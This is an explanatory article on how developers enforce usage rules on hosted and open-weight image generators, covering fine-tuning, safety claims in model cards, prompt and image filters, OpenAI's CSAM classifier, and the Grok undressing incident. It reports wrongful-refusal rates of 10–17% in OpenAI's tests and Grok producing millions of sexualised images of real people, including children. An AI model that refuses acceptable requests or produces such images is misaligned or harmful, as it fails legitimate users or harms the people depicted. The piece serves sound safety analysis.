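# Enforcing usage restrictions on hosted and released image models

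## What is the difference between a hosted image model and a released one?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt, or alters a picture the user supplies. Its main component is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that a developer produces by training on pictures and their captions. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

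A hosted image model runs on the developer's own servers, and people use it through an app or an API, which lets programs send requests and get results back. A released model, also called an open-weight model, is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine. Developers of both kinds set usage restrictions, which are rules on what people may use the model for. A developer's options for dealing with someone who ignores those rules depend largely on whose machine the model runs on.

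### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, is a convenient example because its parts are public. A request goes through it like this:

1. The text encoder, a neural network trained on captioned pictures, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The program fills a small grid with random numbers, or noise. The grid is a compressed stand-in for the picture, and working on it costs much less than working on every pixel.
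3. The denoiser, the largest network of the set, takes the grid and the encoded prompt and estimates which part of the grid is noise. The program removes some of that noise and runs the denoiser again on the result, many times over. The network learned to do this in training, when its developers added noise to real pictures and had it predict what they had added.
4. The decoder expands the cleaned grid into a full-size picture.
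5. A safety filter, which is separate software, examines the picture and blocks it if it breaks the rules.

The number of passes in the third step varies. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a released model from Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by former Stability AI staff. It gives timings for 50 passes with the base version and 16 with a version trained to need fewer.

The text encoder, the denoiser and the decoder consist of weights. The rest is ordinary program code that loads the weights, makes the noise, counts the passes and sends the result to the filter. The filter is often a trained network with its own weights, but the generator works without it. This kind of filter checks a picture after it has been generated and only determines whether the program passes it on.

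A model's weights are just a file. The image generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion weights, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Black Forest Labs says a more compact version of the model runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

Some image models don't work by denoising. OpenAI's (2025) addendum to the GPT-4o system card, a safety report, describes the model's image generation as native to ChatGPT and autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. The model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* is built on a general language model, and it takes in and produces both text and pictures. The division between weights and surrounding code also applies to these systems.

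A host can run checks before an image is generated as well as after. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that first checks whether a request breaks company policy and refuses it if so. If the request passes, a second model examines the prompt and any picture the user has uploaded, then examines the finished image before the user sees it. All these checks run on machines that the user does not control.

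### Changing the model and changing a photograph

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples, and it changes what the model can or will produce. A shop might fine-tune a model on photographs of its products, or an illustrator on her own drawings. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique that appeared in September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion, could teach a model to depict a particular person from as few as three to five pictures (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, so users can fine-tune a hosted model only if the host provides a way to do it.

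Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a new file as big as the old one. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a substitute that trains far fewer numbers. Suppose one layer of the model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in total. Training leaves W unchanged and learns two thin tables, B of 4,096 by 16 and A of 16 by 4,096. When the model runs, the layer uses W + BA in place of W. The thin tables hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as W. The result is a small add-on file that people can swap, load alongside the model and remove. Civitai, a site where people share models and LoRAs, reported that users trained 446,000 LoRAs there in 2024, a figure that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

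Editing an uploaded photograph needs no training. The user supplies the picture and describes the change, and the model produces a new version that keeps the rest. Some tools let the user confine the change to one area. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes how this works in Black Forest Labs' newest model. The user brushes over part of the picture to create a mask, and the model leaves everything outside the mask unchanged. One of the company's examples is replacing an outfit.

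That feature is useful to a clothing retailer, but it also lets a generator start from a photograph of someone who never agreed to its use. According to Kamachee and colleagues, early misuse of Stable Diffusion mainly targeted celebrities, whose likenesses the model had already learned, and personalisation and editing tools then extended it to anyone with a few pictures on social media or in a school yearbook.

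Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes AI-generated material, and its definition does not depend on consent. A sexual image made from a real child's photograph falls under both terms. The exact definitions vary between statutes and between countries.

The number of such images is hard to measure. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to figures that Kamachee and colleagues collected. Those reports also cover things like grooming guides written with AI, so they are not a count of images. Some of the rise may also come from more people reporting.

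### Who runs it, who sees it, who can stop it

| | Hosted model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computation? | The developer | Anyone who has downloaded the weights |
| Who sees the requests? | The developer | Whoever runs that copy |
| Who can change the software? | The developer | Whoever runs that copy, who can change the weights as well |
| Who can withdraw access? | The developer, from one account or from everybody | For copies already downloaded, nobody in practice |

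DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both from 2022, were the first well-known pair of models to show the contrast. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 in April only as a hosted service, where it required registered accounts, filtered prompts and images, and could suspend users. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a filter that downloaders could switch off. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. But the two models also differed in their training data. OpenAI reported filtering sexual content out of its data, while Stability AI trained on a loosely curated collection from the web.

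Some models are both hosted and released, and others fall somewhere in between. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3 Image Klein as a free download and through its API, at prices from $0.009 an image. Any check that the company runs on its API applies only to the API's customers. With FLUX 3.1 Image, businesses can license FLUX weights, fine-tune them and run the result on their own infrastructure. Black Forest Labs then has a contract with each business that holds a copy, but the requests go to the business's machines.

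The host also does not have to be the developer. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* describes a trial service in which NVIDIA runs an older FLUX model under its own terms of service and lists a separate guardrail model beside it. NVIDIA can monitor and shut down that service, but anyone who prefers not to use it can still get the weights from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models.

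Most people who use a released model never handle a weights file. Kamachee and colleagues describe how a model passes from its developer to a distribution platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai, then to people who fine-tune it, and then to apps that need no technical skill. The modified versions go back onto the platforms, where others modify them again. After a few rounds, a person may be using a descendant of the model through an app whose operator has never dealt with the original developer.

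### The models in use in late 2026

The best-known hosted models are OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, which powers ChatGPT Images 2.5, and Google's Nano Banana 2.1. Nano Banana 2.1 has handled generation and editing in the Google Pics app since November (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). Others are Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from xAI (now part of SpaceX), Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, Meta's Muse Image, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3.1 Image. The main released models include Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, Ideogram 4.0, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, FLUX.2 [dev] and FLUX 3 Image Klein. Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, is still available.

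Several of these companies do both. Alibaba offers Qwen-Image-3.0 as a hosted model and has released the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1. The choice need not reflect any difference in size: the University of Virginia's *image generation guide* lists FLUX.2 [dev], which anyone can download for non-commercial use, and FLUX.2 [pro], which is available only through an API, at 32 billion parameters each. (Parameters is another word for weights.)

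Hosted models are ahead on quality. In late September 2026, none of the top 17 entries in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by people's choices between pairs of pictures, was marked as having open weights. The highest-ranked open-weights model, Qwen-Image-2.1, scored 1035, against 1195 for the leader, GPT Image 2.5. A gap of that size usually means that people would prefer the leader's picture about seven times in ten. But Qwen-Image-2.1 ranked above GPT Image 1, the best image model in OpenAI's API in spring 2025, while DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, both from 2022, were near the bottom. So a downloaded model can now make far better pictures than any host could supply in 2022. The ranking predates FLUX 3 Image Klein, which Black Forest Labs places ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 in its own tests.

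### Where a restriction can sit

A usage restriction can sit in written terms, in the surrounding software, in the weights, or with institutions outside the developer.

Written terms are the user agreement of a hosted service or the licence that comes with a released model. They prohibit certain uses and give the developer grounds to act against people who break them, but they do not stop a computer from producing any image.

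The software around an image model can enforce usage restrictions through safety filters, account checks, logs and limits on how many images one person can make. These measures work as long as whoever runs the model keeps that software running, which a host can do.

A developer can also try to build the restriction into the weights, so that the model is bad at making the forbidden images. One way is to leave sexual images out of the training data. Another is concept suppression, which is training that makes a model worse at depicting a chosen subject. Every copy of the model file then includes the restriction. Since fine-tuning changes the weights, the open question with any such protection is its tamper resistance, which is how much further training it withstands before it fails.

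The outside institutions are distribution platforms, companies that run released models for others, legislators, regulators and courts. They can take down a file, close a service or prosecute a person, even when the developer has no relationship with the user.

A developer may well apply the same rule in its usage policies, its software and the model's training. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, and its software checks requests and finished images for them. OpenAI also uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in the model's training data.

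## What does a developer promise when it calls an image model safe?

Developers describe the safety of their image models in announcements, technical reports and model cards. A model card is a document published with a model that sets out its uses, limits and test results; for a hosted product it is often called a system card. Whether a safety statement could turn out to be false matters more than its length. For example, a search of the training data could disprove "We removed known CSAM from the training data", while "We take safety seriously" is consistent with any outcome.

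### What a checkable claim contains

A claim that outsiders can check names seven things:

1. **The harm.** "Misuse" covers anything from spam to child abuse. Even a claim about NCII has to settle which images count.
2. **The user it guards against.** One person types a plain request, another rewords it after a refusal, and a third trains the model further. A measure that stops the first may do nothing about the third.
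3. **The form of access.** The same model may run behind filters in a company's app and without them on a home computer, so a result for the app doesn't carry over to the download.
4. **The measure taken.** "Safeguards" could mean a filter on the training data, a change to the weights or a line in the licence.
5. **The result.** The usual figure is a violation rate, the share of test requests for which a model produces forbidden content. It needs the number of requests beside it.
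6. **The comparison.** A developer can compare a model with its predecessor, with the same model before the measure, or with models that people can already get. The last comparison bears on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models already make possible.
7. **What happens on failure.** This means who receives reports, what the developer then does, and whether it is still able to do it.

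In an invented example, a developer writes that testers sent its hosted editing tool 2,000 requests to undress a clothed adult in an uploaded photograph, rewording each request after a refusal. With a new check on finished images, the tool returned a nude picture 6 times, compared with 90 for the previous version. The developer suspends accounts that make such requests and reviews every reported image within a day. If an outside group ran a similar test and got 200 nude pictures, the developer would need to explain the difference. Readers still couldn't tell from the developer's claim how a downloaded copy behaves.

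The list only helps a reader tell what a developer has committed to, not how well its model is protected. A developer can make a precise claim about a badly protected model, and one that publishes nothing may have done careful work.

### "Reasonable steps"

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024 and opened a waiting list for a preview. The company wrote in *Stable Diffusion 3* that it had taken and was still taking "reasonable steps to prevent the misuse of Stable Diffusion 3 by bad actors". It also said that safety starts with training and continues through deployment, and that it had introduced "numerous safeguards" for the preview.

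Stability AI's statement calls the harm "misuse" and the user a "bad actor". The form of access is clear enough, since the company was offering a preview before a public release. But Stability AI named no safeguard, gave no result or comparison, and did not say what it would do if the safeguards failed. To disprove the statement, a critic would have to show that the company took no steps, or that its steps were unreasonable by a standard it never gave. HotHardware's *Stable Diffusion 3 Unveiled With Legible Text And Multiple Subjects* said of the phrase, "We're not sure exactly what that means".

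The next month, the model's technical report, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), described one concrete measure. Before training at scale, the developers used detection models to filter sexually explicit images out of their data. Someone with access to the data could check this claim. The passage does not give the filter's cut-off or the number of images it removed.

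In June 2024 Stability AI released the weights of a version of Stable Diffusion 3 with 2 billion parameters. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* repeats the sentence about reasonable steps and adds that the company had done "extensive internal and external testing", but gives no results. The promise stayed almost the same, although the company had controlled access to the preview and anyone could keep a copy of the released weights. The company also recommends the model for fine-tuning because it can learn fine details from small datasets, but the announcement's safety paragraph does not mention fine-tuning.

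The vagueness also affected people with no interest in misuse. The new model often drew human bodies badly, and 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes Reddit users blaming the company's emphasis on safety. They guessed that the company had left adult images out of the training data, which it could have confirmed or denied.

### A statement with more in it

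Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) is much more specific. It covers the FLUX.2 family of released models and focuses on two harms, NCII and CSAM. Most of the company's promises fall under five headings.

| Kind of promise | What Black Forest Labs states | How someone could find it false |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It filtered out several categories of nude and pornographic material, and known CSAM with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | By searching the training data, which the company holds |
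| Weights | Several rounds of fine-tuning suppressed certain concepts and cut vulnerabilities by 77–98% compared with earlier versions | By testing the released models; the percentage can be checked only with the earlier versions as well |
| Filters | It supplies filters with its released models and runs filters on its hosted services | By testing the filters and the hosted services |
| Licence | The licences of its most capable released models forbid unlawful use and require filters | By reading the licences |
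| Monitoring | It looks for patterns of misuse in its own services and among outside developers, sends takedown requests and may ban users | By comparing its takedowns and bans with known cases; it publishes no figures for either |

The company also attaches a record of origin to images from its hosted services. For released models, it gives other developers links to the standard so they can do the same.

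Black Forest Labs is unusually clear about which kind of user its safety figures cover. The figures come from tests it commissioned from an outside firm, Cinder, whose testers tried to get forbidden images with written prompts and uploaded pictures but did not fine-tune the models. The company says that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and that it expects its protections to be harder to get around than those of other models. Anyone with the weights and a lawful test could check that forecast.

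The results are all relative, so they don't show how often the models fail. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular released models. That could mean they fail on 0.5% of test requests when others fail on 5%, or on 8% when others fail on 80%. A reader deciding whether to build a public app on FLUX.2 would want to know which is closer to the truth. The reduction of 77–98% leaves between 2% and 23% of the original vulnerabilities, but the company does not give the original number.

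Qualifying words also limit what is promised. The promise about licences covers the "most capable" released models. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base, a smaller member of the family, has a general-purpose software licence, and its model card only encourages people to use filters with it. The card lists NCII among the forbidden uses but also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. Similarly, Black Forest Labs' claim that moderation can remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities applies only to services that run moderation.

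In case its safeguards fail, Black Forest Labs offers an email address for reports and describes takedowns and bans, but it acknowledges that nobody can fully withdraw a model after release. It says the final tests informed its decision to release the models, but not what result would have led it to withhold them.

### What ten developers reported

Few developers of released models publish this much. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten families of released video generators. They chose general-purpose video models from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 downloads on Hugging Face in the month before October 8, 2025. Developers can filter the data and suppress concepts in much the same ways for video models as for image models.

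Four of the ten reports mention filtering the training data for sexual content, each in less than a paragraph. One report, for NVIDIA's Cosmos, describes safeguards added after the main training, and another, for CogVideoX, mentions evaluating what the model could produce. None mentions a staged release, in which a developer opens access step by step and watches for misuse before publishing the weights. Five of the ten licences mention non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

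No developer mentions testing its model after harmful fine-tuning. This is a serious gap, since Kamachee and colleagues identify fine-tuned derivatives as a major contributor to misuse. Testing only the original model misses the fine-tuned versions that many people use.

Of the five model families whose licences mention NCII, only Cosmos also reports any of the four technical measures. The developers of the other four forbid the use but describe nothing they did to make it harder. A developer can add such a prohibition to a licence without changing the model.

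A developer may have taken safety measures that its technical report does not mention, and the survey covered only reports in English, although some of the companies work mainly in other languages. Kamachee and colleagues therefore wrote to the developers of all ten families. Only the CogVideoX team replied, briefly, that it had done some data filtering and some evaluation, but it did not say how much.

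### One sentence about filtering

The best-documented case in the survey is Wan, Alibaba's family of video models. In the technical report for Wan 2.1, Alibaba states that it scored all its training data for NSFW ("not safe for work") content and used the scores to filter out inappropriate material. It gives no further detail and did not answer when Kamachee and colleagues asked for some.

Kamachee and colleagues also estimated which of the ten families people were using for sexual content. They counted search results on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. The table gives Wan's share of the results for all ten families.

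| Where they searched | Wan 2.x share of ordinary results | Wan 2.x share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% |

On Reddit, Wan's share of the sexual results was about two and a half times its share of the ordinary ones, so its general popularity does not explain the figure. On Civitai, Wan dominated both sexual and ordinary videos, with nearly equal shares of each.

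Search counts are rough evidence. A Reddit search result is any post that mentions a model, which may be a question or a complaint. Short search terms such as "Wan" and "Cosmos" can also match unrelated posts. Kamachee and colleagues looked at more than 50 sites and apps but used only the few where they could count results, and those may not be typical. Searching for NCII itself would have been unethical and possibly illegal, so they used sexual content in general as a stand-in, much of which may not depict real people.

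The measure is also inconsistent across sites. On Reddit, LTX-Video, another of the ten, made up a far smaller share of the sexual results than of the ordinary ones. Among models on Civitai and the archive, its share of the sexual ones was more than twice its share of the ordinary ones.

Alibaba's sentence could still be true. The company may have set its filter to remove only the most explicit material, or users may have later fine-tuned the model on the kind of material the filter removed. The counts include fine-tuned versions and can't distinguish between these possibilities. They also cover the later Wan 2.2, while the sentence is about Wan 2.1. Still, the counts make it unlikely that the filter was much of an obstacle to people who wanted sexual videos.

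Genmo, the developer of Mochi 1, also mentions data filtering in less than a paragraph, yet Mochi's share of sexual results was only about a twentieth of its share of ordinary ones, both on Reddit and among models on Civitai and the archive. The two claims are equally brief, but people used the models very differently, so readers can learn little about how a model will be used from a bare statement that its developer filtered the data. They would learn much more from the amount of data removed and a test of the finished model before and after fine-tuning.

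### Model cards in 2025 and 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models of all kinds on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety, though such a field may contain nothing anyone could check.

In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked whether 14 widely used image and video generators, hosted and released, had public cards documenting risks involving children, explicit content and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children. Five generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card. Of the nine cards that existed, three addressed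 explicit content, and only the two for OpenAI's Sora video models addressed children and CSAM. Kale and colleagues stress that a model without this documentation may still have safeguards.

Practice can change within one company. The model card for FLUX.1 was found to cover none of the three subjects, whereas the card for FLUX.2 [klein] covers NCII and CSAM in some detail.

Google's cards for its hosted image models list safety measures but give no results for them. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) names six measures, including dataset filtering, further training and product-level safety filters. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, published three months later, lists the same six. Both cards set out the forbidden content and describe testing by people who deliberately looked for weak spots, but neither gives a violation rate. The later card refers readers to the underlying language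 model's card for more on safety, yet it scores the image model's picture quality against rivals from OpenAI, ByteDance and xAI, with margins of error.

OpenAI published failure rates for ChatGPT Images 2.5. It ran an automated test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how often one would have reached the user. The rate was 1.09% with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models, and 1.64% with the previous version. For sexual prompts, it was 0.52% with Sunburst and 2.07% with the previous version. These rates describe the whole service, including its filters. The service blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, so the model weights alone probably would not do as well.

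OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant. The apparent fourfold improvement in the figures for sexual content probably comes from a handful of images. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the smallest set that fits its percentages has 193, with one unsafe image from the new model and four from the old.

The categories are also broader than the individual harms. The sexual category does not separate pictures of real people from pictures of invented ones, and compromising depictions of real people fall under "other", along with religious satire. OpenAI says it runs additional evaluations on risks to minors, but the card includes no results from those evaluations. So even this card, which gives absolute rates, a baseline and stated limits, doesn't report how often the service produces NCII. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index now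 lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

### The case for saying little

Small teams have limited time and money, and testing for sexual abuse requires people who are willing to look at the results. Kamachee and colleagues accept that some measures, such as staged release, are a greater burden for academics and small developers. But describing what it has already done takes a developer almost no time or money, and it needs only one sentence to say that it did not test the model after fine-tuning. Size also doesn't explain how much developers disclose. Black Forest Labs, which calls itself a small team, published the detailed statement above, while Alibaba described its filter in one sentence.

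A better reason for secrecy is that disclosure, as Kale and colleagues point out, helps offenders find vulnerable models as well as helping well-meaning people find well-protected ones. The worry is greatest for released models, since nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. The chart in Black Forest Labs' own comparison, for example, identifies the most vulnerable model tested, which belongs to another company.

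That is a good reason to withhold successful prompts, the blind spots of filters and perhaps rankings, but not to withhold whether a developer filtered its data, which kinds of user its tests covered, or where to report abuse. People looking for a model that makes sexual videos can try several and compare notes, and they seem to have settled on Wan without any published violation rate. But developers reported so little that Kamachee and colleagues could not directly link particular safeguards to later misuse.

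They suggest that developers stay silent because one that volunteers information attracts criticism that its quieter competitors avoid. Mandatory disclosure would change that incentive, though Kale and colleagues warn that without clear standards companies may comply with vague statements.

Kale and colleagues explain that US law forbids deliberately generating CSAM, even to test a safeguard, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or don't test at all. If a developer reports no violation rate for CSAM, the reason may therefore be the law more than reluctance to publish. The developer can still state whether it screened its training data for known CSAM, which stand-ins it tested, and what it found.

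## What can a developer enforce while it hosts the model?

A host can enforce its rules before, during and after a request, but most of its controls reduce ordinary users' privacy or occasionally block their legitimate requests.

### Before the model runs

Enforcement starts with user accounts. To use DALL-E 2, people had to verify an email address and state what they intended to do with it, as Kamachee and colleagues describe. Anyone can open another email address, so this registration mainly gives the host an account to suspend. A payment card is harder to replace, but requiring one lets the host connect a name to every picture a customer requests and shuts out people who have no card.

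The host next checks the prompt, which catches people who ask plainly for something forbidden. Refusing at this stage saves the computing power needed to generate an image. But the wording often doesn't show whether a request is harmful, since a clothing shop and a harasser may ask for the same change of outfit. A strict check will also turn away some medical illustrators and art students.

If a user uploads a picture, the host can compare the picture's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with hashes of known abusive images. In a letter published by US Senator Jeanne Shaheen, OpenAI says it checks image uploads across all its products against the list from Take It Down, a National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) service for people with intimate pictures of themselves as minors. Customers who meet strict requirements can be exempt. Smaller hosts can use a matching service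 from the Internet Watch Foundation that takes little technical skill to set up, which OpenAI lists in *Build with child safety in mind*, its guide for outside developers.

Hash matching rarely flags an innocent picture, and nobody has to look at the uploads that don't match. However, it only recognises images already on the list, so it misses an ordinary holiday photograph of a classmate, which is the kind of picture someone would upload to make a fake nude. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI therefore also examines the uploaded picture and the prompt together, since each may be harmless on its own.

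### The model's refusals and the check on the finished image

A developer can also train the model to refuse a request or to answer it with an acceptable picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how this training works together with the filters. OpenAI ran the same kind of test as for version 2.5 in both an instant mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request first. An automated grader judged ten times whether each image broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the violating images each check would have caught.

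| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image check missed. Running both is worthwhile because they make different mistakes.

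The filters caught a smaller share in thinking mode, but the thinking model produced far fewer violating images because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. Both modes let through a violating image in just under 1% of attempts.

Checking the finished image catches violations that could not have been predicted from the prompt, including ones the user never asked for. The check has to run on every image, and the host has already used computing power to generate the ones it blocks. OpenAI says safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches.

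Adding another layer of safeguards can also block many legitimate requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of image generation in GPT-4o, 96.9% of attempts ended without an unsafe image when only filters were used, and the service wrongly refused about 10% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the share of attempts without an unsafe image to 97.5%, but it also raised wrongful refusals to 17%. The test cases were difficult, so ordinary customers presumably met fewer refusals. The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report a comparable rate of wrongful refusals, so readers can't tell how often the newer safeguards block acceptable requests.

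Researchers could still get forbidden images from leading hosted models in autumn 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material

A host needs a classifier to find abuse images that are not on any list, including newly generated ones. A classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely it is that an image belongs to a certain category. OpenAI announced one in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on November 16, 2026, and the model card it published the same day (OpenAI, 2026) covers the classifier's design, testing and limitations. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

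OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, in partnership with NCMEC. Besides its main signal for abuse, it has another for whether an image may be AI-generated. Other organisations can use the classifier for free through OpenAI's API if OpenAI approves them. To be approved, they need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on pictures that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. A flag from the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to be right.

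Three companies also tried the classifier before the launch. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

The classifier works much less well for some children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that its main signal caught only about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black in OpenAI's test data, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If live traffic resembles the test data, a host that relies on this signal would miss abuse of Black children at least twice as often as abuse of children in the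 other groups.

ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. Nobody can say whether competing classifiers have the same gaps, because their developers publish no such figures. Outsiders can't simply repeat OpenAI's test, since the images are illegal to possess in most countries.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service makes a million images and 100 of them break the rules. Its classifier catches 95% of the violating images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones. It therefore flags 95 violating images and about 1,000 acceptable ones, so fewer than 9% of the flagged images break the rules.

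The share of violating images that a classifier catches is called its recall. The share of its flags that are correct is its precision. Precision depends heavily on how common violations are, even when the classifier itself stays exactly the same:

| Violating images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |
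| 500,000 | 475,000 | 500 | 99.9% |

Developers tend to test on sets with many violating images because they need enough of them to measure recall. Precision on these sets can be far higher than in a host's live traffic. ROOST says that OpenAI's card explains this difference, which matters to any company deciding how many reviewers to hire.

An improvement like the one OpenAI reports would help in this example, but most flags would still be false. With 48% fewer flags and the same 95 correct ones, the total would fall from 1,095 to about 570, and precision would rise to about 17%.

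The host can also raise the score at which the classifier flags an image. The classifier then produces fewer false alarms but misses more abuse. Even among the high-confidence flags that reviewers checked at fal, more than a quarter were not confirmed as new CSAM.

A host's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly withholding an image annoys the user, who then tries something else, but wrongly closing an account or reporting someone for child abuse does much more damage. In the example, automatic bans would remove more than ten innocent users for every guilty one, assuming each image came from a different person. It makes sense to block images automatically but have a trained person review them before the host accuses anyone.

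Human review somewhat reduces customers' privacy. In the example, reviewers look at about 1,000 acceptable images, some of which may be family photographs or medical pictures. The work is also hard on the reviewers, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that classifiers can reduce how much traumatic material investigators see. A more precise classifier flags fewer acceptable images, which helps both customers and reviewers.

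### Logs, bans and reports

A reviewer may need to see an account's other requests to recognize misuse. A user who changes the clothes in one photograph may be shopping, but one who does this to photographs of thirty classmates is probably misusing the model. Reviewers can only notice this pattern if the host keeps records of prompts and pictures, which are sensitive. Keeping these records longer helps investigations but exposes more people if the records leak.

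Hosts can cap how many images an account makes in an hour or a day, which slows mass production and limits how often someone can retry after a refusal. The cap also restricts legitimate users, such as a designer with a deadline. Hosts can instead suspend or ban particular people, but a banned user may come back under another name. OpenAI says its investigators look for people who return after being banned for illegal activity. It also bans outside developers who fail to fix a persistent problem in their apps.

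In November 2026 OpenAI added an intermediate step to ChatGPT for people who try to find child abuse material. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer pauses, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A mistaken 24-hour pause harms the user much less than a mistaken ban would.

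In the United States, reports about child abuse go to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A report from OpenAI may include information about the user and the child, as well as the illegal image. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to law enforcement. Reporting can therefore do more than refusing service, because police may be able to identify an offender or find a child who needs help.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse occurs on a service. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, and it counts follow-up reports too. ROOST says a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers send too few or none. A company may report a low number because there is little abuse on its service or because it isn't looking for abuse.

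### A change that reaches everyone

When a host finds a weakness, it can fix it on its own servers, and every later request uses the new version. Kamachee and colleagues describe how OpenAI kept updating DALL-E 2 this way as problems came up. Users did not have to install anything, and those who preferred the old version could not keep it.

OpenAI has since made some of these changes faster. Its filters include a model called Safety Reasoner, which applies a written policy to each case, and OpenAI can revise that policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. Early customers therefore get more refusals while OpenAI finds out which ones are necessary. A badly worded rule also affects everyone at once, just as a correction does.

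### Grok's image editing, December 2025 to January 2026

All of this depends on the host wanting to enforce its rules. On December 29, 2025, users of the social network X got a feature for altering photographs with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many uploaded or selected a picture of a real person and had Grok undress that person or put them in a sexual pose.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 9. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the resulting estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 of those showed children.

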